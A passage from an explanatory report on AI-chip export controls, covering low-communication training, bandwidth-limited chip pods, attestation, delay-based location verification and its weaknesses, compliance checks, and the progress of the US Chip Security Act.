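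In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, the groups of chips no longer wait for one another, and a central program merges the updates of those that are ready. In experiments on roughly a thousand real chips, the resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Google developed the method to make training more reliable. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, a cluster divided into 16 independent groups spent 86% of its time on productive work, compared with 40% for a conventional system that could also continue on fewer chips after a failure. Large developers therefore have commercial reasons to keep improving these methods, regardless of export controls.

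It is less certain that they can match the largest centralised training runs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as an open question, and a 72-billion-parameter model is too small to settle it. But an owner of Fixed Set pods would have much better equipment than volunteers on the internet. Meta used groups of 128 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, so a 256-chip pod could hold a full copy of that model with memory to spare. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI training, expects only modest near-term benefits from fixed sets and warns that their effectiveness may fall rapidly.

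### What a stricter limit would cost

A lower bandwidth limit could restore much of the barrier. Scher and Thiergart assume that an evader could exchange data 100 times less often and compress each exchange 100-fold, which would reduce Llama's 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. They suggest a limit of 125 kB/s, or one megabit per second, to slow even this kind of training about 100-fold. The estimate is rough because the compression result comes from fine-tuning (adjusting an already trained model) and the main evidence for rarer exchanges comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

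| | Limit of 1 GB/s | Limit of 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to send 140 GB | 140 seconds | 13 days |
| Time to load Llama 3.1 405B into a pod | 13.5 minutes | 75 days |
| Limit compared with the 85 KB/s needed to run the model on text | 12,000 times as high | 1.5 times as high |
| Limit compared with the 13.1 MB/s needed for low-communication training | 76 times as high | About a hundredth |

The stricter limit would still allow text models to run. Llama 3.1 405B fits on around ten H100s and might run most efficiently on about 128, so a pod of 128 or 256 is large enough. But models that produce images, audio or video could exceed the limit, and loading a model would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow a burst of high speed every 48 hours or so. Developers could misuse these bursts to exchange gradients between pods, but only once every 28,000 or so training steps if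 each step took as long as Llama's, whereas the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite tested gaps of at most 500 steps.

Scientific work that spreads one calculation over many chips would be hindered as much as AI training, because the limit applies to the amount of data, whatever its purpose. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what limit would prevent the largest training runs while permitting such work. Even a strict limit might not prevent some kinds of training. If developers eventually spent most of their computing power on having models generate training data, as Scher and Thiergart think possible, each pod could do that part alone.

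Ansari rates communication limits built into chips "speculative", the lowest level on the scale and below the rating for licensing, but rates limits on external network equipment "near-term". The reasons given for the lower rating are that no chip has such a limit, that the thresholds have not been analysed, and that distributed training has progressed. This progress makes the Fixed Set less useful but doesn't make it harder to build, and the encryption hardware it could use may become standard for commercial reasons. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the features that could exempt a chip from new restrictions. CNAS recommended this kind of exchange.

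## Could a chip prove where it is and that it is unaltered?

Attestation and location verification are less prominent in the 2024 paper than offline licensing and the Fixed Set. RAND's summary, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, refers to "two mechanisms" and mentions neither attestation nor location. Attestation is a supporting part, covered in the paper's description of the H100's security features. Location verification comes more from other research. Scher and Thiergart cite the RAND paper as earlier work on licences, but for tracking location they cite a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne.

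Location verification would also do little for the exemption BIS had in mind, since BIS would already know that an exempted chip was in China. It would be more useful for chips sold to other countries, from which smugglers might send them to China. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a US government that considers extending its controls to third countries because it fears smuggling through them. With reliable reports of where the chips are, companies could continue to sell there.

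### What a signed report shows

Attestation by a current NVIDIA data-centre chip shows an outsider that a particular, genuine chip was running NVIDIA-approved firmware.

Proof of identity alone would help inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in during an inspection for equipment that had already gone to China. Such copies can carry the right stickers, but they can't sign anything because they have no key. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest checking serial numbers first and then confirming the result with attestation from a chip that is switched on.

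The signature does not identify the chip's owner, because the key stays with the chip when someone sells it. To connect a chip with a company, a regulator would need a registry of owners and some way to keep it accurate. Mobile phones offer a partial model, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne's report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Each phone has a unique number, and networks can refuse phones whose numbers are listed as stolen. But a phone is of little use without a network, while an AI chip can work in a private data centre that never contacts a regulator.

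The report also gives little information about how the chip is used, because the same approved firmware can run a weather simulation or train a military model. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) suggests that designs based on trusted execution environments could let an outsider verify how a chip is being used without secret surveillance. That would require trustworthy measurements of the chip's workload as well as a firmware check.

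A valid report might not show that a chip is unaltered, because someone could tamper with the circuits without changing the firmware. Scher and Thiergart also consider it unclear whether current chips would keep their keys secret under physical attack.

### Measuring distance by delay

A chip's signature can also help establish where it is. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

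1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. From the delay, it calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If t is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the signal had at most t/2 for each direction, so the maximum distance in kilometres is:

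D = (t/2) × 200 = 100t

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because network equipment and signing the reply account for part of the delay. If those took two milliseconds, the chip would be within 800 km. But the server could subtract that time only if it knew that the owner could not shorten it.

Each server's delay puts the chip within a circle on the map, so with several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. One server is enough to show that a chip is outside a country if its circle does not reach the border. A server in Kuala Lumpur could accept a 10-millisecond reply and still rule out mainland China. But a server in Seoul would need a reply in less than six milliseconds to rule out the Chinese city of Qingdao, about 600 km away. A server in Gdansk, Poland, would need a reply within one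 millisecond to rule out the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, only about 100 km away.

The method's main strength is that interfering with the connection tends to make the chip look farther away. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip to China and leaves a small computer in Malaysia to receive the server's messages. The computer can't sign the random number, so it has to forward the number to the chip in China, and the extra distance lengthens the delay. But if the smuggler had the chip's private key, the computer could sign immediately and the chip would appear to be in Malaysia.

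Delay-based methods have errors of about 10 to 1,000 km, which is often accurate enough to identify a country but not a building. Satellite positioning is far more precise, with errors of roughly 3 to 100 metres, but IAPS advises against relying on it. The chip would need an antenna and a clear signal inside a metal-filled data centre, and researchers have faked GPS signals with equipment costing about $200. Methods that use mobile-phone masts or internet addresses are also easy to fool.

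### Slow networks and false locations

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS cites a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. Delays can also have little to do with distance. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. By the formula, a reply after 356 milliseconds could have come from 35,600 km away, which is farther than any two places on Earth are apart. A delay that long would neither narrow down the chip's location nor be evidence of smuggling.

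A fast reply is therefore evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one may only mean that the network is bad, so the servers have to be nearby and well connected. IAPS thinks several servers would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, where restricted countries are close, one server might cover only a single city or subregion.

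It is difficult to choose what signal speed to assume. Radio signals travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so an owner might beat the fibre limit with a radio link. A regulator could assume the higher speed, which no signal can exceed, but a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip could then be up to 1,500 km away. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS expected this rule to fail many correctly located chips, perhaps more than half.

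A regulator could instead estimate distances from typical internet speeds, which would give smaller circles but make cheating easier. If ordinary traffic in a region covers only 100 km per millisecond, the server would calculate a distance of 500 km from a 10-millisecond round trip. But an owner who leased a private fibre line, with no congestion or detours, could be almost 1,000 km away. Such lines are widely available, and much of the research on locating computers by delay assumes that nobody will use them.

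IAPS cites experiments in which attackers shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km by slowing its replies, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In other research, attackers who controlled a third of the servers could shift the result by about 700 km. Errors this large are a serious problem for a regulator that wants to find a chip anywhere in the world. They matter less if the regulator only wants proof that the chip is not in a restricted country. It can then set a time limit and treat the chip's location as unproven if the reply is slower, so slowing the replies would only make a chip fail. The servers could also all be in permitted countries, where a hostile government would find it harder to take them over.

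RAND held a later workshop in April 2024, where 13 experts discussed four mechanisms. According to RAND's June 2025 account, some participants similarly considered narrow designs more feasible. A narrow location check would test only whether a chip is outside certain countries, without needing its precise position or information about its workload.

Even a good test can't show whether a chip that doesn't respond is in China, in a warehouse, or in a data centre without an internet connection. A regulator needs a registry of the chips that should respond, and some consequence for those that don't. Scher and Thiergart point out that renewing an operating licence could depend on a location report. Without such a link, an owner who ignored the test would risk an investigation, but the chip would keep working at full speed.

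### Checks that could start within a year

The argument for starting with location is that much of the technology already exists. CNAS gave country-level location verification as its example of a mechanism that could be introduced immediately. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at under $1 million to develop the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. This is still very little compared with the profits of large chipmakers.

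Their paper examines ten ways of checking compliance that could be in use within about a year. Two concern who the customer is, two concern what the chips are for, and six concern where the chips are. The table shows those six with the paper's ratings.

| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
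| Inspection through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, only during setup |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive |
| Response-time check | High | Not invasive |

The "high" rating for response time is reasonable against a smuggler who wants to avoid attention, but generous against a state. Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn about private fibre lines and captured servers, and IAPS accepts that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably get round the check. It would still make large-scale evasion harder, because the owner would have to keep false locations consistent for thousands of chips. The check works only after chips are installed and connected to a network, so it would miss chips that disappeared during shipping.

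Random return requests would cover one of these weaknesses, since they do not depend on keeping the chip's key secret. BIS would choose serial numbers from a registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. If an owner had sent a tenth of its chips to China, 20 random requests would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs. However, the staff who received the chips would have to recognise copies and swapped serial numbers, and BIS would first have to create the registry.

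Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods. Response times could provide a continuous first check, followed by video or a visit if something looked wrong. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A single test during the inspection would have found every chip in the right place, but regular tests would have stopped getting fast replies soon after the chips left.

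BIS could not do all this alone. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect even that to close the gap in its resources. They would give much of the work to exporters and to private auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. In May 2025, Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on exported chips classified under export control numbers 3A090 and 4A090. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the mechanisms could include regular location checks through a server, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version of the bill in March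 2026.

The committee's text does not require technology inside the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition of "chip security mechanism" that covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, which include location signals. Avellar and Grunewald quote a stricter wording, apparently from an earlier version, under which the mechanisms must "implement location verification". A mandate under the committee's text might therefore lead to more inspections and no new chip features.

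The department would have one year after the Act became law to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It would have to rely on techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. This favours inspections and response-time checks over hardened chips, which researchers think could take years to develop. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, considers a year too long and objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance. The second objection is stronger, because an owner who knows the date of an audit can bring chips back in time or install dummies.

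By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing. Congressional leaders wanted to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to pass the defence bill, which he said contained export-control legislation from Cotton and others.

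Another of the three bills, Banks's AI Overwatch Act, would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The United States currently allows sales of the older H200 to China case by case. The two bills would ban sales of the best chips to China outright and require checks on controlled chips sold elsewhere, instead of creating the exemption that BIS considered in 2023.

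### NVIDIA's position and China's reaction

The chip industry opposes the mandate. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA may have been more positive in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an *MIT Technology Review* interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Act, said that NVIDIA's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". But Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes Foster as saying that the company never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

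NVIDIA's development work is better evidence than Foster's recollection. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary version of the response-time method has worked on H100 chips, and NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. The software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. This evidence largely refutes the claim that such checks are infeasible, at least when owners cooperate. It does not show that the software could withstand a hostile owner, so the association can still fairly call the checks "untested" in that case.

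The software is also optional. A cloud company might turn it on to track its equipment or reassure a regulator, but a smuggler would not. For export control, the government or NVIDIA would have to make its use a condition of sale and follow up on chips that stopped responding. In a public statement in August 2025, NVIDIA rejected back doors and "kill switches" in its chips, arguing that they would create weaknesses for hackers and damage trust in American technology. It contrasted them with optional software that the user controls. NVIDIA's argument against a remote off-switch is strong, but it applies less to a response-time check, which cannot stop the chip and reveals only its identity and approximate distance from a server. Any new channel into a chip still needs careful security work.

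A few days earlier, on 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, and had referred to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. When Congress moved to put the three chip bills into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The United States would learn little from a location check on chips that it had knowingly allowed into China, but if NVIDIA built the check into every chip, Chinese customers would receive it too. Those who already suspect a back door would have to trust NVIDIA that the check reports only location, unless the company let outsiders examine the firmware.
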